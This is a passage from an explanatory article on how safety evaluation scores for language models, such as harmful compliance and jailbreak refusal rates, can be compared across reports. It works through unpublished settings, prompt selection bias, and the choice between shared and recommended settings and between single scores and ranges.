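Published settings also help outsiders find configuration errors, which they have little chance of catching otherwise. OpenAI made such an error in its first evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and corrected the scores on September 22.

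Readers can catch some errors by rerunning the test, but only if the prompts are public. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. This is a good reason, but it means no one else can repeat the measurement, so the published settings matter more. HELM Safety uses public benchmarks, so others can repeat its tests, but developers may have trained their models on the prompts.

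### Two rates with no clear ranking

Suppose one report gives model A a harmful compliance rate of 3% and another gives model B a rate of 8%. Both evaluators used the same 400 prompts, the same judge and one response per prompt. Model A ran with greedy decoding and a system prompt that stresses safety, while model B ran at temperature 1 without a system prompt. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the settings could still account for all of it.

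Let $k_A$ be the factor by which model A's rate would rise under B's settings, and $k_B$ the factor by which model B's rate rises between A's settings and B's. The two missing rates are

$$R_A(\text{B's settings}) = 3\% \times k_A \qquad R_B(\text{A's settings}) = \frac{8\%}{k_B}$$

Earlier results roughly show how large these factors can be. Gemma 7B's rate was 1.6 times as high without a safety prompt as with one, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 4.2 times as high through the API as on claude.ai. The claude.ai prompt does more than stress safety, and neither comparison changed the temperature, so the true factors could be below 1.6 or above 4.2.

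| $k_A$ | $k_B$ | Greedy, safety prompt | T = 1, no system prompt | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.6 | A 3%, B 5.0% | A 4.8%, B 8% | A under both settings |
| 4.2 | 4.2 | A 3%, B 1.9% | A 12.6%, B 8% | B under both settings |
| 4.2 | 1.6 | A 3%, B 5.0% | A 12.6%, B 8% | A with the prompt, B without |
| 1.6 | 4.2 | A 3%, B 1.9% | A 4.8%, B 8% | B with the prompt, A without |

Every row is consistent with both published rates. If the settings affect both models equally, their order reverses when the factor passes 8/3 (about 2.7), which is well inside the range.

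One more run can show which model has the higher rate under one set of conditions, subject to sampling error. Testing model A at temperature 1 without a system prompt takes 400 responses and gives a fair comparison under B's settings. A company that plans to use the safety prompt with greedy decoding should run model B that way instead. Neither run would separate the effects of the system prompt and temperature, because that requires changing one at a time.

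Real reports usually differ in their prompts and judges as well. Mazeika and colleagues dismissed comparisons between earlier papers because their output limits differed.

### Conclusions that survive missing settings

Comparing rates within one report is usually safer than comparing them across reports, because the evaluator probably used the same prompts, judge and script for every model. The same decoding setting can still affect models differently, so the ranking applies only to the conditions tested, even if they were not published.

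The choice of prompts can also favour one model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, and it warns readers to expect low scores for those models. If it built the cyber tests the same way, part of the 32.5-point gap comes from how the prompts were chosen.

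The bias can be large. For example, an older and a newer model might be equally safe, each complying with 20% of 1,000 attack prompts, with success on one model independent of success on the other. If a developer keeps only the 200 prompts that worked on the older model, the older model refuses none of them and the newer one refuses about 80%. The two models would have the same refusal rate on prompts written without reference to either.

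A published rate for an old model may also change between reports. OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest versions of earlier models, and it advises readers not to compare these values directly with scores from previous cards, because the policies, graders and data have changed. Anthropic warns that each risk area in its multi-turn tests has its own scoring rules, so a higher score in one area than in another doesn't mean that the model is safer there.

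A gap between reports can be convincing if it is larger than the missing settings could plausibly explain. If only the temperature is missing and both evaluators probably stayed at 0.7 or below, temperature is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, since greedy decoding changed no model's rate by more than 5 points in Xie and colleagues' tests. The same gap is less convincing if the system prompt is also missing, because a safety prompt lowered one model's rate by 13 points. If a report omits the safeguards or the reasoning setting, hardly any gap is large enough to be convincing, because changing either one can change a rate by more than 60 points, as it did for SecureBio's variants and for R1-7B.

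Knowing the direction of a setting's effect can help even when its size is unknown. If model A had shown 3% harmful compliance *without* a safety prompt and model B 8% *with* one, at the same temperature, A would probably be safer under both conditions. The ranking would reverse only if removing the prompt lowered B's rate or adding it raised A's. Either is possible, but in Xie and colleagues' comparison, the safety prompt lowered harmful compliance for both Llama and Gemma.

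If the published rates still can't be compared, a small rerun is often enough to compare the models. For example, three responses from each of two models to 440 public prompts make 2,640 in total. The evaluator can use the same settings and judge for both models and compare them prompt by prompt. The new rates may differ from both published ones, which is fine if the aim is to rank the models rather than reproduce either report.

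### Shared settings or each model's own

An evaluator who tests several models can give them all the same settings or use the values that each developer recommends. Shared settings remove one explanation for a difference in rates. They also prevent a developer from recommending a cautious system prompt for the tests when most of its customers will never use that prompt.

But the same temperature doesn't make every model equally random. Because temperature divides the scores, a model that scores refusal 5 points above compliance has the same odds of refusing over complying at temperature 1 as a model with a 3-point gap has at 0.6. Training can make a model's scores more or less spread out, so 0.7 may be close to greedy decoding for one model and fairly random for another. Some models also write nonsense at settings that work well for others.

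Recommended settings avoid most of these problems and better represent what users see, but they make results harder to explain because a lower rate might come from the model or from its settings. This matters to a researcher who studies training methods, and much less to a business that will use the model with those settings.

Full standardisation is no longer possible, because some leading models restrict the temperature or the thinking setting. Recent Claude models run only at a temperature of 1, so a test that includes them can't use any other temperature for every model. The evaluator can always use the same prompts, judge, scoring rules and number of responses for every model. HELM Safety standardises the benchmarks in this way, but it scores *XSTest* with a language model, whereas Röttger and colleagues labelled responses by hand.

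For readers choosing a product, the main result should come from each model's recommended settings. A second run at temperature 1, with top-p and top-k off and no system prompt, gives researchers a common reference for models that allow those settings. The report should mark every exception in the ranking itself, because few readers will look for it in an appendix.

### One score or a range

A single score is convenient for a ranking or a purchasing rule, and Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one in its Safety Index. Combining settings is riskier than combining tests. Averaging the API and claude.ai results gives a harmful compliance rate of 2.90% for Fable 5.1 and 2.56% for Opus 5, which makes Opus 5 look better. But Fable 5.1 had the lower rate on claude.ai, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, given Anthropic's margins of error, so someone using the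 average to choose a model for the app would pick the wrong one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a curve across reasoning-effort levels instead of a single score. Such a curve lets customers find the score at the level they use and see whether a small change in effort would matter.

A range is useful only if each rate is labeled with its settings. The company with the support assistant might report 6.2% under the product's settings, 4.1% with greedy decoding and 11.8% without the system prompt. Reporting only "4.1% to 11.8%" would hide that most of the rise comes from removing the prompt, which customers can't do. The range would also look like a confidence interval, though it measures the effect of the settings, not sampling error. Ranges tend to widen as evaluators test more settings, so a model tested under four settings may look more stable than one tested under twenty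 even if it isn't.

One model can have a lower rate than another under every setting even when their ranges overlap heavily. For example, one model might score 2%, 4% and 6% under three settings while the other scores 3%, 5% and 8% under the same three. A table with one row per setting would show this difference, which the ranges alone would hide.
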